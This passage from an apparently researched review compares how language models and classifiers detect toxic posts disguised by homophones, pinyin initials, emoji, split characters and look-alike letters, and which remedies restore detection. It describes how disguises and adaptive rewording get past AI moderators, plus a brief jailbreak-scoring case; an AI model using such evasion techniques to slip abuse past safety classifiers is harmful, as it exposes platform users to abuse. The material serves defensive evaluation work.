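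The most closely matched models are Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B in the study by Guo and colleagues. Both are open-weight, are about the same size, and answered the same instruction without reasoning. Qwen caught about 12 points more of the offensive comments, but it also flagged more than twice as many harmless ones, and it separated the two slightly less well overall (a lower d').

*On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test of training language. It compares two small BERT models, each with 110 million parameters, one trained only on Danish text and the other on text in 104 languages. After the same further training on labelled Danish comments, the Danish-only model had an F1 of 0.39 for offensive comments and the multilingual model 0.31. This suggests that more training text in the right language can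 help, but the test included only about 40 offensive comments and none that were deliberately disguised.

### Model size

Within one family, miss rates vary irregularly with model size. In Kang and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter version had a higher miss rate than both smaller and larger versions. It also did worse than them on ordinary posts from the public collections, missing 42 percent, so its weakness isn't limited to disguised text.

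A larger model can detect more toxic text without being a better moderator. Among the three Qwen2.5 models tested on PCR-ToxiCN, recall rose by almost 17 points from the smallest to the largest, but false positives nearly doubled and d' barely changed, so most of the gain came from a lower threshold for flagging text as toxic.

In EvoHarmBench, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B missed 98 and 93 percent of the abusive posts after rewording, compared with 62 percent for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The gap may reflect a large benefit from size, but Qwen 3.6 Plus is also a newer generation, and Jian and colleagues didn't measure false positives.

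### Open or closed weights

If open-weight models miss more reworded toxic text, the reason must be something that tends to go with openness, such as smaller size or different safety training, because publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers.

The results don't show a consistent difference between model families. In CITA, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B missed less than the closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and the closed commercial services from Tencent and Baidu missed the most. In EvoHarmBench, GPT, Claude and Gemini did best.

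The Qwen results on CNTP compare a hosted model with an open-weight one from the same family, though the two also differ in other ways. With the main instruction used by Yang and colleagues, Alibaba's hosted Qwen-turbo caught 15 percentage points more of the disguised insults than the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, but with the shorter instruction it caught 24 points fewer.

### Exposure to disguised text

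A model that has seen many disguised insults in training might recognize more of them. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training copies of Qwen3-8B on different Chinese collections, with the same number of examples and the same settings. The table shows each copy's accuracy on 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless texts from CNTP.

| Training collection | Accuracy on CNTP |
|---|---|
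| SWSR (sexism) | 49.5% |
| COLD (offensive comments) | 50.9% |
| SCCD (cyberbullying) | 86.7% |
| ToxiCN (the source of CNTP's sentences) | 96.5% |
| CNTP | 97.6% |
| Mixture of all five | 98.5% |

Copies of a single model trained on different data had scores almost 50 points apart, far more than the gaps between families on CNTP. The copies trained on SWSR and COLD did worse than a rule that flags everything, which would score 66.7 percent.

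It's less clear that exposure to disguise caused the improvement. Training on ToxiCN, the source of CNTP's posts before they were disguised, helped nearly as much as training on CNTP. Familiarity with the same kinds of posts and the same standard of toxicity may have been enough. Kang and colleagues removed direct overlaps between training and test texts, but they may not have counted a disguised copy of a training sentence as an overlap. CNTP's harmless sentences also keep their ordinary spelling, so a model trained on CNTP could learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity.

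In another controlled test, Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a moderation platform and found almost no benefit. Miss rates on reworded abusive posts changed by less than 4 points, from 98.3 to 94.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, 93.2 to 92.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, and 96.8 to 97.0 percent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers don't report how many training posts contained disguises. Such training may also help less when the attacker can keep trying new wordings.

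These experiments show what training data can do, but they don't explain the differences between GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. To explain those differences, we would need to know how much disguised abuse each developer included in its training data.

### Stricter and looser thresholds

Differences in threshold explain the PCR-ToxiCN ranking better than any other cause. Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B had the highest recall, but the four Qwen-family models had the lowest d' values. GPT-4o ranked sixth of seven on recall but had the highest d'. The ranking would probably be very different if the models were compared at equal false positive rates.

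A looser threshold for flagging text could also explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B missed much less than the others in CITA, on both plain and disguised text. We can't check this without false positive rates for the seven moderators.

However, GPT and Gemini missed more than Qwen and DeepSeek in CITA but less in EvoHarmBench, which we would not expect if each family had a fixed threshold. Thresholds can also depend on the instruction, and families may react differently to the same instruction. On CNTP, changing only the instruction moved Qwen-turbo from first to last of three models.

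### Different ideas of toxicity

Different thresholds alone can't explain some disagreements between models. In CITA's tests on public collections, GPT-5.4 missed 46.7 percent of the offensive comments in COLD, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 55.4 percent. On the cyberbullying texts in SCCD, GPT-5.4 missed 61.6 percent and Claude 40.2 percent. If Claude simply had a higher threshold for flagging text, it would have missed more in both collections. The two models must differ in which kinds of hostility they recognize or count as toxic.

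EvoHarmBench shows a similar split between categories. Of the seven frontier models, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest abusive posts (46.8 percent) but the most gambling and fraud posts (97.7 percent). Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest gambling and fraud posts (71.2 percent). A model's rank across all harmful content is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects toxicity.

### Swear words as a shortcut

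A model may also treat swearing as evidence of hate. Ye, Song and colleagues tested this with four open models, Perspective API and Llama Guard 3 in *Profanity as a cue*, a study for the March 2026 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. They edited sentences from HateCheck by masking a swear word, replacing it with the label "profanity", or adding a swear word to a sentence that had none.

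Hiding the swear word lowered every model's accuracy on hateful sentences but made them all much better at recognizing harmless swearing. Using the label instead caused a much smaller drop on hateful sentences, which suggests that models respond more to the presence of swearing than to the particular word. Adding a swear word to clean, harmless sentences caused many false alarms, especially in the larger models. Some of the drop from hiding the word may be justified because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, doing so can remove the hate itself.

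The researchers also tested the models on unedited texts from REACT, a multilingual hate speech collection. The table shows the share of texts each model flagged when answering directly, averaged over five groups, some of which are small.

| Model | Hateful, no swearing | Hateful, swearing | Harmless, no swearing | Harmless, swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 13% | 60% | 0% | 5% |
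| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 3% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 80% | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 90% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 3% | 17% |

Every model flagged texts with swearing more often, whether or not they were hateful. The larger Qwen3 model flagged almost twice as many harmless texts with swearing as the smaller one, but it also caught more hate. Both have a d' of about 2.0 on texts with swearing, so the larger model again seems to have a lower threshold for flagging without being better at distinguishing hateful texts from harmless ones.

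Ye and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard 3 is more robust than the other models. It held up better on the edited HateCheck sentences, but the REACT results don't show the same advantage. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23 percent of harmless texts that contained swearing, nearly three times as many as Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from the same family.

The study's introduction states that step-by-step prompting often amplified the reliance on swearing, but its results section reports this mainly for smaller models. On REACT, false alarms on harmless swearing rose from 12 to 22 percent for Qwen3 8B and fell from 17 to 11 percent for Gemma 3 12B. However, Gemma's detection rate for hate without swearing also fell, from 77 to 53 percent. The step-by-step prompt told the models to check for profanity first, which could have strengthened this reliance regardless of any effect of reasoning.

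A model family that relies heavily on swear words to detect toxicity should lose more of that ability when writers disguise those words. Ye and colleagues masked swear words and didn't test respelled ones. Nobody can recover a word from a mask, so their results don't measure detection loss.

### Differences that come from measurement

The Danish study shows how answer formats can affect a ranking. Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models with eleven instructions, on 3,289 comments from Facebook and Reddit. No model or instruction was consistently best. The researchers counted an answer as "not offensive" if their software couldn't find a verdict in it. On the plain yes-or-no question, this happened with 41 percent of Gemma's answers, 13 percent of Qwen's, 3 percent of Llama's and 2 percent of Mistral's.

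Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of insults but gives an unusable answer to 41 percent of all texts. Its measured detection rate would be only 47 percent:

0.80 × (1 - 0.41) = 0.47

Adl Zarabi and colleagues measured macro F1 on a balanced test and averaged it over all the instructions. When they left out unusable answers, the score for Gemma without further training rose from 0.59 to 0.66. Among the models they had trained further, Qwen rose from 0.63 to 0.68 and overtook Gemma, which stayed at 0.65. The new ranking isn't reliable either, because only 49 percent of the further-trained Qwen model's answers were usable.

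The labels also don't match the question models were asked, which was whether a comment was hate speech. The collection labels any comment with profanity as offensive, so a model would score higher by using swearing as a shortcut than by correctly separating it from hate.

The study also compared these models with specialised detectors built on BERT. Even without further training, several of the open models beat the best detector's F1 of 0.66 on the balanced test, but that score was easy to beat because the detector had flagged every comment. On the natural mix, where 13 percent of comments were offensive, the highest F1 among the trained open models was 0.70 after training on a balanced set and 0.62 after training on the natural mix. Replacing the Danish letters æ, ø and å with ae, oe and aa, a common spelling change, generally lowered the open models' scores.

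Rankings of specialised detectors depend on who wrote and labelled the test texts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 test of detectors on hate speech written by language models. With human labels, an open detector called TweetHate came first, with an F1 of 0.844, just ahead of OpenAI's moderation service at 0.838. On a newly generated set labelled by GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's service came first on every measure. Becker and colleagues suggest that it did so because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini.

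The ranking of detectors also changed with the model that wrote the texts. On texts by GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service had the highest F1 (0.941) and a detector called BERTHateXplain had the lowest (0.809). On texts by the Chinese model Baichuan2, BERTHateXplain had the highest (0.778), while OpenAI's service scored 0.675. EvoHarmBench's main test used a single model to reword all the posts, so its ranking could also change if a different model reworded them.

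The re-test also found a mistake that inflated the original miss rates. The original researchers selected 120 hateful texts that OpenAI's older service flagged at a threshold of 0.055, but judged the disguised versions at 0.37. Six of the texts scored below 0.37 in their original wording, so they already counted as misses. On a new sample chosen with consistent thresholds, miss rates were 6.2 points lower on average, although chance may explain part of the difference.

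The type of task can also affect models differently. Gugg and colleagues asked five older models to summarize harmful requests instead of responding to them. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, 39 of Mistral's responses changed from harmful to harmless for every one that changed the other way. For GPT-3.5 the ratio was 18 to 1, but for Llama 2, Qwen2 and DeepSeek it was close to even. Comparing families on only one of these tasks could therefore give a misleading impression of which is safer.

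In one case, a large gap between two Llama versions nearly disappeared when researchers changed how they scored the responses. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful requests to each of seven models. They first counted an attack as successful unless the response was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. By this rule, attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 16.8 percent of cases and against Llama 3.1 8B in 40.8 percent, the highest rate of the seven. When a language model judged the content of the responses instead, the rates were 17.2 and 18.4 percent.

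Most of the gap came from punctuation. The list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so the rule counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successes. Llama 3.1 had 102 apparent successes, only 60 more than Llama 3, and at least 49 of them were these miscounted refusals. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet checked the content judge against human labels, so the new rates are provisional.

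## Can detection be restored without flagging harmless text?

Researchers have restored much of the lost detection in tests, in some cases with hardly any more false positives. A new instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for insults written as pinyin initials from 51 to 94 percent, while the share of harmless sentences it flagged rose only from 2.7 to 3.2 percent. But CNTP's harmless sentences have normal spelling, so this result doesn't show how the model would treat harmless text with odd spelling. When Wang and colleagues disguised harmless text too, models flagged more of it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guard model trained on disguised text, reports the same effect.

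### Examples in the instruction

Yang and colleagues added ten examples of each disguise to their CNTP instruction, with labels and short explanations of what made the text toxic. They tested this on two models and three disguises. The last two rows of the table show other remedies they tried on GPT-4o-mini.

| Model and remedy | Split characters detected | Pinyin initials detected | Emoji detected | Harmless sentences flagged |
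|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, main instruction | 56.0% | 41.7% | 59.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with examples | 81.8% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, main instruction | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, restoring the text first | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on ten examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |

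With the examples, DeepSeek-V3's detection rate for pinyin initials rose by 45 percentage points, and it flagged only about 6 more of the 2,696 harmless sentences. GPT-4o-mini flagged about 35 more harmless sentences.

The examples probably have to show disguised text. The longer instruction that lowered detection in another of the study's tests also contained eight labelled examples, but all had normal spelling. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught only 25.5 percent of the pinyin initials.

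A model can label a disguised sentence correctly but still misinterpret it. Native speakers checked the models' interpretations of these sentences, and Yang and colleagues call the share that a model got wrong its misinterpretation rate.

| Model and remedy | Split characters misread | Pinyin initials misread | Emoji misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with examples | 70% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 73% | 60% | 30% |
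| GPT-4o-mini, restoring the text first | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on ten examples | 74% | 63% | 43% |

For instance, one sentence says that someone looks like a monkey and that it's no wonder people discriminate against them. GPT-4o-mini, given examples in its prompt, read the split characters for "monkey" as "dog" and those for "discriminate" as a vulgar word for a prostitute, but still correctly labelled the sentence toxic.

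These rates are rough. Nearly all correspond to whole numbers out of 23 to 31 sentences, so the samples were probably about that size. There is also no rate for the main instruction, so we can't tell whether the examples made the models better or worse at reading.

The reason a model flags an insult matters, because a model that flags toxic text it can't read may also flag harmless text it can't read. Yang and colleagues warn that both remedies, giving the model examples and training it, can lead to overcorrection, but their false positive rates clearly support this only for training.

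### Training on ten examples

Yang and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples from CNTP. Training on 10 examples raised detection above 95 percent for all three disguises, but also raised the false positive rate from 2.7 to 30.6 percent. More examples didn't lower the false positive rate, which was 32.8 percent with 20 and 31.3 percent with 40.

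One harmless comment, written with emoji in place of some words, admires someone for running five kilometres every day and jokes that the writer's own leg would break. The trained model flagged the comment as offensive and cited the broken leg.

In a stream where 27 of every 1,000 posts are toxic, as on Bluesky, catching more of them would also mean flagging more harmless posts. If all 27 used pinyin initials, GPT-4o-mini with its main instruction would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 26 harmless posts. With examples in the instruction, it would catch 25 and flag 39 harmless posts. After training on ten examples, it would catch all 27 but flag 298 harmless posts.

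A stricter threshold could undo some of this damage. Training raised the d' for pinyin initials from 1.9 to 2.7. If an operator could bring the trained model's false positive rate back down to 2.7 percent, the formula implies that it would catch about 79 percent of the initials, compared with 51 percent before training. Using the examples in the instruction would catch more, about 90 percent. For emoji, training lowered d' from 2.6 to 2.2, so the trained model would catch only about 59 percent at the old false positive rate, fewer than before training.

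The paper doesn't say whether the training examples included harmless sentences. If every example was toxic, the model may have learned mainly to answer "toxic" more often.

### Adding the pronunciation

Software can add pinyin to Chinese text so that the model doesn't have to infer how the characters sound. Xiao and colleagues concluded that this made detection worse, while Guo and colleagues found it useful.

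In ToxiCloakCN, adding pinyin to the sentences with homophones lowered the macro F1 of the three smaller models by 0.018 to 0.028 under Chinese instructions. GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741, although Xiao and colleagues write that all the models got worse. On the original sentences, adding pinyin lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.796 to 0.763. Adding pinyin to every post could therefore make detection worse overall on a site where most posts have normal spelling.

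Guo and colleagues tested the idea on the RedNote comments with two models. Each cell shows the result without pinyin first, then the result with it.

| Model | Recall | False positives (of 250) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% → 50.0% | 6 → 9 | 1.82 → 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.4% → 58.0% | 37 → 39 | 1.11 → 1.21 |

GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and flagged three more harmless ones. Its d' hardly changed, so a slightly lower threshold could explain the whole gain. Qwen2.5-32B's d' rose a little, but in a test of 500 comments, chance could produce a rise that small.

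The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. GPT-4o, the only model tested in both, did better on disguised text with pinyin in each study. Its gain, converted to macro F1, was 0.034 on the RedNote comments and 0.014 on ToxiCloakCN.

Differences in the data may explain why the second gain was smaller. The software behind ToxiCloakCN replaced words whether or not they were part of the insult, so much of the pinyin was for words that didn't affect the verdict. In the offensive RedNote comments, people had disguised the offensive words. The instructions also differed. Xiao and colleagues only asked the models to take the pinyin into account, while Guo and colleagues also warned them in their standard instruction that the text might contain homophones.

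The smaller models in ToxiCloakCN may have gained nothing from pinyin because they were less able to use it. On Phun-Bench, small models were also worse than large ones at naming an idiom from its pinyin.

### Restoring the original text first

A moderator can also try to recover the original wording before judging it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a single instruction to look for signs of hidden toxicity, restore any disguised words and then judge the restored sentence. This gave the best overall results on CNTP, with detection rates of 94 to 97 percent, few false positives and the lowest misinterpretation rates.

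Step-by-step reasoning had lowered recall on the RedNote comments, so the gain here probably came from more than reasoning. Yang and colleagues' instruction named three kinds of disguise to look for and included worked examples of them, and they then tested it on the same three. They didn't try the instruction on homophones, which caused the largest losses on CNTP.

*Breaking the Cloak!* describes a separate program that changes homophones back to the words they disguise before moderation. It first searches the text for anything that sounds like a word on a list of toxic words, ignoring tones and treating sounds that some dialects merge, such as "n" and "l", as the same. This finds most disguised words but also many harmless ones. For example, the Chinese word for "clean" sounds much like a word for an internet troll.

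A language model then filters the matches by comparing two versions of the sentence:

score = log P(sentence as written) - log P(sentence with the toxic word)

P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. Suppose the sentence as written has a probability of one in a billion and the version with the toxic word has a probability of one in a million. With base-10 logarithms, the score is -9 - (-6) = -3. A negative score means that the toxic version is more likely, so the program makes the replacement. With several candidates, it starts with the lowest score and recalculates after each replacement, because every restored word changes the context for the others.

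The next table shows how well this works on the ToxiCloakCN homophones. Precision is the share of changed characters that really were disguised.

| Method | Disguised characters found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sound matching alone | 92.7% | 11.4% |
| Filtered with BERT | 59.5% | 84.3% |
| Filtered with Baichuan2-7B | 69.1% | 91.0% |

The filter removes most of the false matches, but it also rejects many correct ones. The remaining errors can put insults into harmless comments, because every replacement comes from a list of toxic words. With Baichuan2-7B, the program wrongly changed 0.18 percent of all characters. At that rate, about one in 20 comments of 30 characters would contain an error, or fewer if the errors cluster in the same comments.

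The study measures only how well the program restores text. No moderator judged the restored sentences, so we don't know how many more insults a moderator would catch or how many more harmless posts it would flag. The researchers recommend that people check every text flagged with this method.

Detection is easier to restore when each disguised character has only one likely original. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, used fixed rules to replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, remove stray spaces and repeated letters, and turn digits back into letters. Six kinds of disguise had lowered the classifier's macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and the rules raised it to about 0.474. The rules completely undid the effect of look-alike letters. Similar rules would do less for Chinese homophones, because each can have several likely originals.

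### Training on thousands of disguised texts

The best evidence that training can restore detection comes from KOTOX, which contains disguised versions of both toxic and neutral Korean sentences. Lee and colleagues trained the same classifiers on about 5,500 pairs of disguised sentences. Each cell shows the F1 score after training on normal spelling, followed by the score after training on disguised text.

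| Classifier | Original texts | Disguised texts |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 → 77.2 | 65.9 → 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 → 92.0 | 70.0 → 85.0 |
| XLM-R | 95.1 → 96.3 | 53.7 → 89.6 |

All three classifiers improved on disguised text and did no worse on the original sentences. XLM-R gained the most, but the figures for RoBERTa's 15-point gain are more reliable.

The classifiers can't have achieved their scores just by treating odd spelling as toxic, because half of the disguised sentences are neutral. But the false positive rate may still be too high for a large platform. If XLM-R made as many errors on neutral sentences as on toxic ones, an F1 of 89.6 would mean it flagged about 10 percent of the disguised neutral sentences.

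*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* measures this problem directly in a guard model with 600 million parameters. The model screens requests to chatbots, so the results don't concern insults alone. The paper reports that in a Russian test, the model wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 harmless requests in normal spelling (1.6 percent) and 500 of 3,599 disguised ones (13.9 percent). Changes to the training data that reduced misses on disguised text repeatedly increased false positives on it, and vice versa. All the versions were the same size, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a larger model would avoid this trade-off.

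Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the toxic replies from CITA and on harmless texts from public collections. They compared it with a copy trained on a mixture of five public collections. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless texts from each collection.

| Test collection | Trained on CITA replies | Trained on the public mixture |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| SWSR | 91.3% | 90.6% |
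| SCCD | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| CNTP | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| ToxiCN | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| Average | 92.0% | 90.8% |

The model trained on CITA replies averaged 91.97 percent, slightly higher than the 90.83 percent of the model trained on the public mixture. Without SCCD, the cyberbullying collection, the public-mixture model would lead by 92.3 to 91.5 percent. It also did better on CNTP, the only one of the five collections made specifically to test disguised text, but the mixture included training texts from CNTP, which may explain that advantage.

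Accuracy doesn't separate misses from false positives. On CNTP, the model trained on CITA replies made 82 errors. If all of them were on harmless texts, its false positive rate would be 16 percent, and if all were on toxic texts, it would have missed 8 percent of those.

### Disguises absent from training

Most of these gains come from tests that use the same kinds of disguise as the training data or the instruction. Lee and colleagues used the same rules to disguise their training and test sentences. The sizes of the two sets suggest that they kept all versions of a sentence in the same set, so the classifiers probably hadn't seen the test sentences in any form during training.

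Three open models trained to restore disguised neutral sentences were also tested on text from outside KOTOX, 144 disguised reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. The scores are chrF, which measures shared character sequences, before and after training.

| Model | KOTOX sentences | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 → 36.3 | 11.4 → 22.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 → 34.4 | 5.8 → 29.4 |
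| Bllossom | 14.1 → 40.0 | 15.8 → 30.6 |

Between half and nearly nine-tenths of the improvement carried over to the real reviews. But even on KOTOX, the trained models scored far below the native speakers' 82. The study didn't test whether the classifiers also detected more toxicity in real disguised text.

Small changes to a known disguise can also cause problems. One disguise used to test the Russian guard model replaces letters according to a fixed table. An early version of the training data replaced six of those letters differently, so the test contained substitutions the model had never seen. The researchers had to match the two tables and rebalance the training data to improve the result.

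Training on plain text seemed to be enough for Kang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B to detect reworded toxic text in CNTP without flagging harmless text, but not for XLM-R to do the same on KOTOX. The models and languages differ, and only KOTOX's harmless texts are disguised.

The program in *Breaking the Cloak!* needs no training, and replacing its table of similar sounds with one of similar shapes could adapt it to look-alike characters. But it finds only words on its list, so someone has to keep adding new insults. It also doesn't handle emoji or split characters.

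Writers who keep changing their wording are a harder test for any fixed training set. Jian and colleagues trained their three small models on platform posts, half of them harmful, then reran the repeated rewording from the start against each model. The overall miss rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2 to 91.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6 to 92.5 percent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The clearest improvement was on pornography rather than abuse, with Qwen3-4B's miss rate falling from 98.6 to 79.0 percent. The study doesn't report how the trained models did on the posts before rewording, so the training may still have helped against writers who don't adapt to the moderator's verdicts.
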